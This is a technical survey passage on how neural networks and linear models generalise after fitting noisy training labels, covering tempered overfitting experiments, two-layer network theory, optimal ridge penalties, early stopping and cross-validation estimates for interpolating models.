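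Mallinar and colleagues measure the error e on test images with correct labels. If the test labels had the same noise as the training labels, the test error would be p + (1 − 2p)e, as for linear classifiers with flipped labels. If the task has no other noise, the excess error is (1 − 2p)e.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues trained the networks without weight decay or dropout, to make an exact fit easier, and usually averaged their results over three or five runs.

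| Task | Network | Version without an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | Wide ResNet | – |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | Wide ResNet | – |
| SVHN house numbers, 0 or 1 | Wide ResNet | stopped early |
| MNIST digits, odd or even | three layers of 1,024 units | one pass through the data |
| CINIC-10 photographs, ten classes | VGG-19 | – |
| Points on a sphere, all in one class | three layers of 1,024 units | – |

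The Wide ResNet and VGG-19 are both convolutional networks, but only the Wide ResNet has connections that skip layers. In every task, the networks trained to an exact fit had a tempered profile. Test error rose with the amount of noise, and in the experiments that varied n, it levelled off above the optimum as n grew.

The sphere task shows this most clearly because there is almost nothing to learn. Every input belongs to the same class, so the best classifier ignores the input. The experimenters flipped a share of the labels and trained on up to 360,000 points. Even so, the fitted networks misclassified some new points at low noise levels.

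The SVHN networks that stopped training early did much better. Mallinar and colleagues chose the stopping point by cross-validation for each noise level and sample size. As the sample size grew, the error of these networks approached zero, even when a sizeable share of the labels was wrong. The MNIST networks behaved the same way after one pass through the data. Since the architectures were identical, the difference came from how long the networks trained.

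Mallinar and colleagues also observed that the classification profiles all seem to approach straight lines with slope one, but they do not explain why. One-nearest-neighbour prediction has the same profile in the limit. By this measure, a fitted network averages away very little noise. With 10% of labels flipped, a network with this profile misclassifies 10% of new inputs, judged by their true labels, whereas linear interpolation between neighbours in ten dimensions would misclassify only about 1%.

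The results show that fitting noisy labels does substantial harm at the sample sizes tested, but a curve that flattens at these sizes does not prove that the excess error stays above zero as the sample grows. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and an excess error that shrinks as 1/ln n, as in some benign linear models, would look almost flat over that range. Mallinar and colleagues note that larger datasets and models remain untested, and that some tasks may still allow benign overfitting.

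### One training run through time

Mallinar and colleagues tracked a regression network with four layers of about 500 units during training to see when the harm from fitting noisy labels begins. The inputs were random points on a sphere, and every label was 1 plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² = 1. The best predictor always outputs 1, so its test error, measured against noisy labels, is σ² = 1.

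Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of passes. At first the training and test errors fell together, and by time 3 the test error was close to 1. Around time 4, the training error dropped below 1. Since even the true function has an average error of about 1 on the training labels, any further drop has to come from fitting noise. The training error then kept falling, while the test error rose and eventually levelled off above 1, at a level that hardly depended on the number of examples.

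The same network was therefore nearly optimal early in training and showed tempered overfitting at the end. Theory from 2025 explains this progression in two-layer networks.

### Why the signal comes first

Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, study simplified images with two patches each. One patch contains a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the true class y = ±1. The other contains random noise that is independent of the class and has variance s² in each of its d coordinates. Some training labels are flipped. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches, and the filters are trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

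A filter can respond to the signal, which all examples share, or to the noise patch of one particular example, which lets the network memorise that example's label. Every correctly labelled example pushes the filters towards the signal, and every mislabelled one pushes them away. Only one example pushes them towards its own noise patch. If a share τ of the labels is flipped, the update equations imply that at the start of training the response to the signal grows faster than the response to a single noise patch by a factor of about

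(n/2)·(1 − 2τ)·‖μ‖²/(s²d).

The factor n/2 appears because a ReLU filter responds to the signal in only one of the two classes. The ratio is about 8 in the paper's synthetic test, which uses 100 examples with 10% of labels flipped, ‖μ‖ = 20, s = 1 and d = 2,000.

By the end of the first stage, the network assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. The correctly labelled examples then have small losses and hardly affect the updates. The mislabelled examples still have large losses, so they dominate the updates, and the network starts to memorise their noise patches.

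Han and colleagues prove that both stages occur when the patches have many more than n² dimensions and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. At the end of the first stage, the test error on true labels is at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C. When the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the flip rate, or half the smaller rate if the two classes have different flip rates.

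The lower bound depends on an unusual test distribution, in which each test input reuses a noise patch from the training set, with fresh noise added, to imitate backgrounds that recur in real photographs. If a test image shares a patch with a mislabelled training image, the network can give it the same wrong label. The theorem does not show that memorisation harms predictions on images with entirely new noise.

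Han and colleagues also trained a VGG network on the airplane and automobile images in CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of wrong labels that the network reproduced first fell and then rose to 100%. Its accuracy on test images stayed below that of a network trained on the correct labels.

A network can memorise noise even when every label is correct. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analyse a similar two-patch model with a signal so weak that noise memorisation dominates from the start. They prove that gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired while the test error is at least 24%. To prevent this, they flip a small random share of the labels afresh at every step. An example's label then keeps changing, which limits how much of its noise patch the network can memorise. The training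 loss no longer approaches zero, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²), for another constant C.

### Wider networks overfit later

How long the good period lasts is the subject of Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. Their network has m hidden units and outputs

(1/m)·Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

where training adjusts both the output weights a_i and the directions w_i. The inputs are Gaussian with d coordinates, and each label depends on the input along one hidden direction, plus noise of variance σ². As the network grows, so does the training set, with n/(md) held fixed.

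Fitting noise requires large output weights. By a 1996 theorem of Peter Bartlett, the ability of such a network to match random noise is at most proportional to A·√(d/n), where A is the average size of the output weights. Since n is proportional to md, this is proportional to A/√m. An exact fit therefore needs A to be at least of order σ√m, while learning the hidden direction needs only weights of order 1. If the weights start small, Montanari and Urbani find three phases of training:

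- Up to a time of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and in suitable cases both reach σ².
- Between times of order 1 and order m, the output weights grow slowly. The training error edges down and the test error changes little.
- From a time of order m, the output weights approach the size needed to fit the noise. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises.

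In the last phase, the hidden units also turn away from the relevant direction they had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". The final test error is that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. If the output weights start at order √m instead, the network largely skips the first phase. It learns the best linear approximation to the target and then fits the noise.

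Most of this analysis replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and covariances. Simulations of real two-layer networks with d = 200 agreed well with the predictions. Montanari and Urbani also prove, without the Gaussian replacement, that the output weights grow at most linearly in time and that the generalisation gap at time t is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m. A substantial gap therefore cannot appear before a time of order m^(1/4), which is much earlier than the predicted time of order m.

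They conclude that larger networks start to overfit later, but this holds for a fixed ratio of examples to weights, so a network with twice the width is also trained on twice as much data. The result does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a given dataset.

### Exact fits chosen at random

These theories attribute a network's accuracy to the path gradient descent takes. Alternatively, most exact fits may predict well, although Chen and El Alaoui found the opposite for linear classifiers with many more features than examples.

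Mücke and Steinwart (2025), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, show that among sufficiently large networks with zero training error, some have very good statistical guarantees and others fail as badly as possible. Two recent theorems address which kind is typical.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider a "teacher" network that generates the labels and a "student" network that fits them. They draw the student's weights at random from all exact fits. If n is larger than

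(number of student weights) − (dimension of the set of weights that reproduce the teacher everywhere),

they prove that the test error is exactly zero with probability one.

Each new example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which lowers the dimension of the set of wrong exact fits by at least one. The weights that reproduce the teacher satisfy every such equation, so their set never shrinks. Once the set of wrong fits has a lower dimension than the set of weights that reproduce the teacher, it takes up no volume among the exact fits, and a random draw from them has zero probability of picking a wrong one.

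The threshold can be far below the number of weights, because a large student network can reproduce a small teacher network in many ways. Suppose both have ten inputs, one output and one hidden layer, with 5 hidden units in the teacher and 100 in the student. The student can switch off each of its 95 spare units by setting that unit's output weight to zero, which leaves the unit's 11 other parameters free to take any value. In this case 157 examples are enough, even though the student has 1,201 parameters.

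The theorem assumes noiseless labels, a student that can represent the teacher exactly, and a smooth (analytic) activation, such as the hyperbolic tangent but not the ReLU. The argument fails when labels are noisy, because weights that reproduce the teacher no longer fit the training labels. Yoshida and colleagues tested the threshold on linear networks with two, four and six layers, drawing weights at random until the training loss was below 0.01. The results were consistent with the theorem, although the test losses did not reach zero because the fits were only approximate.

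Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study ReLU networks when some labels may be wrong. They take a network of width W and depth D and draw its weights uniformly from all settings within a fixed range that fit the labels to within a small tolerance. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, approximates the true function. They measure error as the probability that a prediction differs from the true value by more than the tolerance.

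Their proof compares two volumes. A weight setting with error above t fits n clean examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so bad exact fits are rare among all settings. Good exact fits are more common, because the small network can be embedded in the large one in many ways. Strongly negative biases switch off the spare units, after which the weights leading out of those units can take any value. Only about wW of the W² weights in each layer have to stay near particular values. If these good settings make up a share V of all settings, the probability that a random exact fit has error above t is at most e^(−tn)/V. The error is therefore at most of order log(1/V)/n, which works out as

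wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. The number of weights in the large network is about W²D, so the bound can be useful with fewer examples than weights if W is much larger than wd.

With m wrong labels among the n, the small network no longer fits the data. The proof adds narrow bumps to it that reproduce the wrong labels and leave the function unchanged almost everywhere else. This raises the bound to order

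dW(wD + m)/n.

If a constant fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound falls no lower than order Wε, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the small network.

Madhow and Wang compare this floor to tempered overfitting, but it is a floor in an upper bound, so the actual error could be lower. The bound is also weak, because for a network of width 100 it exceeds 1, the largest possible error probability, once more than about 1% of labels are wrong, even without the omitted factors. The result holds at a suitably chosen n, with depth proportional to n, and the guarantee eventually worsens as log n.

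Neither theorem describes gradient descent. Yoshida and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stochastic gradient descent behaved much like random sampling from the exact fits. The theorems show that a network can generalise from noiseless data with a simple explanation without any contribution from the optimiser. They provide much less support for this conclusion when labels are noisy.

### Separating the task from the memorised labels

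A network that has fitted noisy labels still contains much of what it learned before it memorised the noise. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, 2026) trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong until it fitted every training label. They then tried to remove the memorised labels by editing the weights.

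The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights, averaged over a set of examples. Because of this averaging, a weight direction that matters for many examples gets a large eigenvalue, while one that matters for only one memorised example gets a small eigenvalue. Bernstein and colleagues computed the matrix for each layer and kept only the part of that layer's weights along the top k eigenvectors.

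In a convolutional layer near the output, this worked when the matrix came from correctly labelled examples. As k increased, test accuracy peaked before the network had recovered all the wrong labels. At intermediate k, the network also assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true classes, at a rate well above chance. The separation was weaker when the matrix included mislabelled examples. In the first layer, both versions of the matrix gave some separation.

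A related experiment replaced the wrong labels with 500 images of pure noise, each given a random class. With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on real images but assigned fewer than 30% of the noise images their training labels. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together, and no number of directions separated the two.

The results suggest that a network stores the task and the memorised labels in partly different weight directions, at least in some layers. The method is of limited use for repairing a network, because the cleanest separation requires knowing which labels are correct.

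### Whether language models interpolate

A current system is in this regime if it is trained until it reproduces its training labels. Whether it gets there depends on the number of passes through the data as well as the number of weights. Image classifiers like those above, trained for dozens of passes, can fit their labels exactly, but a language model that sees each text once is not trained to that point.

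Montanari and Urbani note that, under weak assumptions, the generalisation gap vanishes if training never revisits an example. Each batch then contains only new examples, so the loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the current test error. A model trained this way can have far more weights than it needs to fit the data exactly and still not interpolate.

A language model can nevertheless memorise passages. Bernstein and colleagues cite findings that large language models reproduce substantial parts of their pretraining data. They also build on work by Merullo and colleagues, who used the same kind of eigenvalue analysis to remove memorised content from trained language models. Reproducing some passages falls far short of fitting every next word exactly, which is impossible if the same context occurs twice with different continuations.

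Training repeatedly on the same data more closely resembles the experiments in this section, especially when the dataset is small, as in much fine-tuning. Bernstein and colleagues saw the resulting overfitting in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it on sequences of numerical examples, each generated by a linear rule from a limited set that was reused throughout training. Its predictions for new rules first improved, then worsened as it memorised the training rules. Keeping only the top Fisher directions in one of its feed-forward layers recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced accuracy on the memorised ones.

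## Whether stopping short of an exact fit lowers the test error

When a model fits noisy labels exactly and predicts badly, some of the error may come from the exact fit and some from signal that the sample does not determine, which no method could recover. Comparing the exact fit with the best penalised or early-stopped model on the same data shows how much of the error comes from each.

### The best ridge penalty for uncorrelated features

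Measure the coefficients along the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, with eigenvalues μᵢ. Ridge regression multiplies the true coefficient βᵢ by μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) and adds noise of variance σ²μᵢ/(n(μᵢ + λ)²). If the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, βᵢ² averages r²/p, and direction i adds

(λ²r²/p + σ²μᵢ/n)/(μᵢ + λ)²

to the excess error. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = σ²p/(nr²) = γ/SNR.

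The eigenvalue drops out, so the same penalty is best for every direction. Each contribution then simplifies to σ²/(n(μᵢ + λ)). In the limit of large n and p, Hastie and colleagues give the sum in closed form. One can rearrange their result so that the excess error is σ²e, where e is the positive solution of

λe² + (1 − γ + λ)e = γ.

The table compares this with the unpenalised fit, which is exact for γ above 1. The values are excess errors for σ² = 1, so they don't include σ² itself.

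| γ | No penalty, SNR 1 | Best ridge, SNR 1 | No penalty, SNR 5 | Best ridge, SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.59 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.09 | 0.64 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The exact fit causes most of the error near the interpolation threshold, but very little of it at γ = 10 and SNR 5, where most of the error comes from signal the fit misses. The best ridge fit always has lower error than the null predictor, whose excess error is 1 at SNR 1 and 5 at SNR 5.

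With the best ridge penalty, more data no longer makes predictions worse. For 200 features and an SNR of 5, the excess error of the minimum-norm fit nearly triples between 100 and 180 examples, while that of the best ridge fit falls from about 3.1 to 2.0. Wu and Xu (2020) prove in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that the error of the best ridge fit always rises with γ, even for correlated features, as long as the signal has no preferred direction.

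### Zero and negative penalties

The best explicit ridge penalty can be zero or negative when the signal lies mainly in high-variance directions, because the low-variance directions already act as a ridge penalty. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) found real datasets with many more features than examples on which no positive penalty improved on the minimum-norm fit. They also prove that adding random features to any linear model and taking the minimum-norm fit is asymptotically equivalent to adding a positive ridge penalty. In a similar model, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that the best explicit penalty equals the best total penalty minus the implicit one, so it can be negative.

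The earlier example with 1,000 training examples shows the effect. Ten directions of variance 1 carry the signal, and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.001 amount to a penalty of 0.1. Ridge regression on the ten strong directions alone would need a penalty of only 0.002 at an SNR of 5. With an explicit penalty λ, the equation for the total penalty κ becomes

Σ s_i/(s_i + κ) + nλ/κ = n,

and the formulas for bias and variance keep their form. For σ² = 1 and an SNR of 5, the excess error is lowest at λ ≈ −0.028, where it is 0.051 instead of 0.060. A more negative penalty would shrink the signal less but enlarge the weak coefficients that carry the fitted noise. At an SNR of 1, the best penalty is about +0.01 and barely changes the error. The sign switches at an SNR of about 1.4.

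A negative penalty does not give an exact fit either, because the fitted values overshoot the labels. At λ = −0.028 the training error is about 0.17. In this example, the exact fit is therefore the best ridge fit only at the SNR where the optimal penalty changes sign, although it is close to the best over a wide range of SNRs.

Wu and Xu derive general conditions for the sign of the best penalty when p > n. Without label noise, the best penalty is negative if the expected squared coefficients increase with the variance of their directions, and positive if they decrease. Noise always favours a larger penalty, so the best penalty eventually becomes positive as noise grows. When p < n, the best penalty is never negative.

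Negative penalties are useful only at new inputs. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive an equation for the penalty that minimises the error on new labels at the training inputs. In the notation used here, it is

λ·Σ μᵢ²βᵢ²/(μᵢ + λ)³ = (σ²/n)·Σ μᵢ²/(μᵢ + λ)³.

Both sums are positive, so λ must also be positive when the labels are noisy. An exact fit has no bias at the training inputs, and a negative penalty has no excessive shrinkage to undo.

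An ordinary ridge penalty weights all squared coefficients equally, which is a poor choice when some coefficients are likely to be much larger than others. Wu and Xu show that the best weighted penalty divides each squared coefficient by its expected square. With these weights and noisy labels, the best λ is positive again. A negative optimum therefore indicates that the ordinary penalty shrinks the wrong coefficients. In the worked example, least squares on the ten strong directions has an excess error of 0.01, a fifth of the excess error under the best negative penalty.

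### Training error far below the noise level

For uncorrelated features, the ridge fit with the lowest test error has a training error well below the noise variance σ². At γ = 2 and σ² = 1, its training error is 0.56 at SNR 1, 0.24 at SNR 5 and 0.019 at SNR 100. In these cases, it would be too early to stop when the training error reaches σ², a common rule of thumb based on the idea that any further reduction fits noise.

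Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, prove that this is unavoidable. They assume more features than examples and a signal with no preferred direction. At low noise, the training error of the best linear estimator is approximately

σ⁴/(σ² + r²(1 − 1/γ)),

which shrinks as σ⁴ while the noise level shrinks as σ². Any linear estimator with a higher training error has a higher test error, and beyond a multiple of σ⁴ the added test error is at least proportional to the training error. If the noise and the prior distribution of the coefficients are both Gaussian, the result covers essentially every estimator, linear or not.

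At γ = 2, SNR 100 and σ² = 1, these limiting formulas give the following excess errors.

| Fit | Training error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0 | 51.00 |
| Best ridge | 0.02 | 50.96 |
| Best linear fit with training error at the noise level | 1 | 51.13 |
| Ridge with training error at the noise level | 1 | 52.1 |

Stopping at the noise level gives a higher test error than fitting exactly, so in this sense memorising noise is necessary. But 50 units of each fit's excess error come from signal outside the span of the training inputs, and the differences between the fits are small by comparison. An exact fit is also not optimal, since the best ridge fit is still slightly better.

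Cheng and colleagues extend the theorem to correlated features, but its lower bound on the test error added by stopping short of an exact fit weakens as the ratio of the largest to the smallest feature variance grows. They note that the bound becomes vacuous for kernel regression.

### How prior knowledge changes the answer

Methods for sparse signals work by avoiding overfitting, which seems to contradict this theorem. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) reconciles the two by allowing almost any prior distribution for β. The estimator with the lowest expected test error is then the Bayes estimator, the average of β given the training data. Any estimator that predicts nearly as well must make predictions close to the Bayes estimator's, so it must also have nearly the same training error.

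Two numbers bound that training error. Conditional on the training inputs, let q be the probability density of Xβ, the vector of noiseless labels. For a prior with mean zero, define

V = E‖Xβ‖²/n and J = E‖∇ log q(Xβ)‖²/n.

V is the variance of the noiseless labels. J is their Fisher information, which is large when the density has sharp peaks or ridges. Cheng and Barber prove that

σ⁴/(V + σ²) ≤ training error of the Bayes estimator ≤ σ⁴/(J⁻¹ + σ²).

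J⁻¹ is never larger than V, which gives three ranges of noise:

- If σ² ≤ J⁻¹, any estimator with a training error above Jσ⁴ is suboptimal. Cheng and Barber describe memorisation as necessary here.
- If σ² ≥ V, any estimator with a training error below σ² − V is suboptimal, so too close a fit is harmful.
- If σ² lies between J⁻¹ and V, the bounds do not settle the matter.

The bounds coincide when the noiseless labels are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance v, because then V = J⁻¹ = v. The Bayes estimator predicts v/(v + σ²) times each training label and leaves a residual of σ²/(v + σ²) times the label. Since the labels have variance v + σ², the training error is

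σ⁴/(v + σ²).

This is 10% of the noise level when σ² = v/9, 50% when σ² = v and 90% when σ² = 9v. Nothing abrupt happens at the shared threshold σ² = v. The words "necessary" and "harmful" are informative only well away from that threshold, since at σ² = J⁻¹ the limit Jσ⁴ equals σ².

For uncorrelated features and a Gaussian prior with no preferred direction, V tends to r² and J⁻¹ to r²(1 − 1/γ), so memorisation is necessary at low noise, as in the 2022 theorem. The threshold is much lower if most of the signal is known to lie in a few features. Suppose γ = 2 and n/10 known features carry 99% of the signal, with the other 1% spread over all p features. Cheng and Barber's approximation then gives J⁻¹ ≈ 0.006r², compared with 0.5r² without that knowledge. If the known features carry all the signal, the Bayes estimator's training error at low noise is about 0.9σ², the same as for least squares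 on those features. A prior that favours sparse coefficients without specifying which are large also has a small J⁻¹.

The middle range can be complicated. Cheng and Barber simulate a prior under which noiseless labels cluster around +1 and −1, with variance η around each value. With η = 0.001, J⁻¹ is about 0.001 and V about 1. The optimal training error as a share of σ² is then roughly 9% at σ² = 0.0001, 97% at 0.1, 55% at 1 and 91% at 10. At the lowest noise level, the small deviation from ±1 is best estimated from the label. At σ² = 0.1, the label still shows which of the two values is right but gives little information about the deviation, so the estimator treats nearly all of the label's distance from that value as noise. At σ² = 1, even the choice between +1 and −1 is uncertain, and the best prediction again follows the label part of the way. Cheng and Barber leave open whether a simple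 rule covers this range.

### A phase diagram for early stopping

Early stopping limits how closely a model fits its training labels without adding a penalty to the loss. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) determined exactly when it helps in a kernel model. A share ε of the training labels is random, and each of the rest is the sign of a linear function of d uncorrelated input coordinates. The model is trained by kernel gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent on the fitted function, with squared loss and no penalty until the fit is exact. The test error is the share of new inputs for which the prediction differs from the sign of the linear function.

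When n is proportional to d, the matrix of kernel similarities acts like a multiple of

XXᵀ/d + b·I.

The first term comes from the linear part of the kernel, which learns the rule. The second comes from the higher-order part, which makes it possible to fit the random labels and works as a built-in ridge penalty. Different kernels have different values of b, and the critical value is

b* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

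This is the best ridge penalty from the start of the section, expressed in different units. A linear function of the inputs explains a share a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π of the label variance, and the rest acts as noise. The SNR is a²/(1 − a²), and b* = 1/SNR.

The three regimes are as follows, with test errors computed from their formulas for ε = 10% and 1.5 examples per input coordinate.

| Built-in penalty | Best time to stop | Test error of the exact fit |
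|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1, below b* | before the exact fit | 26.9% |
| b = b* ≈ 0.94 | at the exact fit | 24.6% |
| b = 10, above b* | at the exact fit | 26.1% |

Gradient flow learns the lowest-variance directions of the training inputs last. When b is below b*, these directions add the most noise per unit of signal, so late training raises the test error, whereas when b is above b*, they add the least, and the test error falls until the fit is exact. But the built-in penalty is then too large, so the kernel isn't necessarily good just because early stopping doesn't help.

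At b*, the exact fit has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. The boundary depends only on ε, not on the number of examples or the starting point. For a kernel with b = 1.89, early stopping helps only when more than 26% of labels are random. The gains that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mark on their diagram are small, ranging from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

Ridge regression with a kernel below the boundary reaches the same 24.6% error without fitting the labels exactly, if the explicit penalty makes up the difference b* − b. The critical kernel's advantage therefore comes from its total penalty. Early stopping comes close to this error but never matches it, because no single stopping time shrinks all directions in the right proportions. The result assumes a rule with no preferred direction, and the boundary can move if the rule lines up with high-variance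 inputs.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová first trained neural networks on images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each with a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". They tested the networks on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. The models ranged from a convolutional network with a fixed random first stage to deep residual networks, with about 1, 10 or 100 trained weights per training image. The trainable networks ran for 1,500 passes through the training set, with squared loss and no weight decay. Each curve averages about 30 runs.

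In the fixed-feature and the smaller or shallower models, the test error eventually rose as the models learned the automobiles' labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had learned every automobile's label, and it hardly rose afterwards. The same pattern appeared with cross-entropy loss and randomly shifted and mirrored images, and when cats and dogs had the random labels instead of automobiles. In further tests on a residual network, it held with up to 80% of labels random.

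These networks interpolate only in the sense used for classifiers. Their squared training loss was still positive and slowly falling after 1,500 passes, so the experiment does not show what happens when the scores are fitted exactly. The kernel theory shows that such behaviour is possible, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that the networks learn anything like the critical kernel.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, in which early stopping greatly improved a Wide ResNet trained on house numbers with flipped labels. The tasks, training procedures and sample sizes all differ, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters. The random labels may also have already raised the test error before it levelled off, so a flat test error late in training does not show that they are harmless.

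## Estimating and bounding test error when training error is zero

Choosing between an exact fit and a penalised or early-stopped one requires some knowledge of test error, which a training error of zero does not provide. This knowledge can come from held-out examples, from using the training data in a different way, or from a theorem.

### Held-out examples

If a classifier has test error R, its error rate on m held-out examples has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/m). The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained without regularisation misclassified 14.25% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard error is √(0.1425 × 0.8575/10,000), or 0.35 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 13.6% to 14.9%. The calculation doesn't use the number of weights or the training error. With 100 test images, the interval would be about 14 points wide.

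This interval relies on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the error measured on m test images is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true error. For 10,000 images and δ = 5%, that is 1.4 percentage points.

Testing many models on the same test set makes the best result look too good. If 100 networks all had a true error of 14.25% and their measured errors were independent, the lowest measured error would typically be about 13.4%. To cover M models, Hoeffding's bound needs ln(2M/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which for 100 models widens the margin from 1.4 to only 2.0 points. But this correction assumes that nobody used earlier test results to design later models.

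Wrong labels in the test set cause a different bias. With two classes and 10% of the test labels wrong, a classifier with 5% error on correct labels has a measured error of 14%, by the earlier formula for flipped labels, ν + (1 − 2ν)e. The order of the classifiers stays the same, so it is still possible to find the best one with noisy labels, but the differences between them shrink by a fifth and are harder to detect. The order can change if flips are more common in one direction.

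### Leaving out one example at a time

Labels held out for testing can't be used for training. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses every example for both by fitting the model n times, each time leaving out one example and testing on it. For minimum-norm regression, the leave-one-out error can be computed from a single fit.

Let K = XXᵀ be the matrix of inner products between the training inputs. The minimum-norm fit is a combination of the training inputs with weights K⁻¹y. Suppose that we leave out example i, and that the fit to the others predicts ỹᵢ for it. Now put the example back with the label ỹᵢ instead of yᵢ. The fit stays the same, because it already matches every label and no shorter vector matches even the other n − 1. It is still a combination of the other inputs, so its weight on xᵢ is zero. Changing the label from yᵢ to ỹᵢ lowers that weight by (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ(yᵢ − ỹᵢ), and therefore

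(K⁻¹y)ᵢ − (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ(yᵢ − ỹᵢ) = 0,

yᵢ − ỹᵢ = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The leave-one-out estimate of test error, including σ², is the average of the squares of these n residuals. Hastie and colleagues derive the same formula by taking the limit of a well-known shortcut for ridge regression, and note that it also holds for kernel regression, where K is the matrix of similarities.

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ by their average, which gives

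GCV = n·‖K⁻¹y‖² / (tr K⁻¹)².

The two farms with equal rainfall and nearly equal temperature, from the explanation of the peak, illustrate both methods. Their features are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 1), and their yields were 2.5 and 2.6. K has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2.01), and the shortcut gives residuals of 2.425/2.01 = 1.21 and 0.1/1 = 0.1. The second residual is easy to check, since a fit to the first farm alone predicts 2.5 for the second farm. The leave-one-out estimate is (1.21² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.73 and the GCV estimate is 1.30. Two examples are far too few for either method, and both estimates are well below the full fit's test error of 2.29.

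For large samples the estimates are accurate. With uncorrelated features of unit variance and γ above 1, tr K⁻¹ is about 1/(γ − 1) and tr K⁻² about γ/(n(γ − 1)³). Substituting these into the GCV formula and averaging over the noise and the direction of the signal gives

σ²γ/(γ − 1) + r²(1 − 1/γ),

which is σ² plus the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator.

Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* that both estimates also converge to the test error when features are correlated. Their theorem applies to the test error of the model fitted to a particular training set, not only to an average over training sets, and holds uniformly over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values. It assumes a linear relation, feature variances between fixed positive limits in every direction,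 and noise with a finite moment of some order above four. In their example with 6,000 observations and 12,000 features, both estimates followed the test error closely whether the best penalty was positive or negative.

The theorem excludes the exact fit at γ = 1, because the smallest eigenvalue of K/n approaches zero there. The linear assumption can be relaxed. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, shows that GCV still works if the nonlinear part of the relation vanishes as n grows. The paper also cites a 2022 result by Patil and others that allows general nonlinear relations under a stronger condition on the labels.

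Five-fold cross-validation is less reliable near the interpolation threshold, because it fits each model to only four-fifths of the data, which changes γ. Suppose there are 200 uncorrelated Gaussian features, with an SNR of 5 and σ² = 1. With 180 examples, the expected test error is 11.0, but cross-validation fits models to 144 examples, for which the expected error is only 5.0. With 250 examples, the expected test error is 5.1, but cross-validation fits models to 200 examples, so p = n and their expected error is infinite.

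A biased estimate of the error can still be good for choosing a penalty. Han and Xu (2023, *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*) prove that when p > n, the penalty chosen by GCV or k-fold cross-validation is nearly optimal for prediction. For most directions of the true coefficient vector, this penalty also nearly minimises the error in the coefficients and the error at the training inputs.

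### Noise that a model stores and noise that it expresses

No such shortcut exists for most neural networks, and validation labels may be scarce or wrong. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proposes a way to choose between interpolating classifiers without held-out labels. The method would distinguish the label noise that a trained model retains from the part of that noise that affects its predictions at new inputs.

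Every interpolator of a given training set stores the same amount of information about the labels, however well or badly it predicts. Given the training inputs, the n labels have an entropy of n·H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about a label, in bits, once the input is known. Anyone with the model and the training inputs can read off every label, so no uncertainty remains. The model therefore stores exactly n·H(Y|X) bits about the labels.

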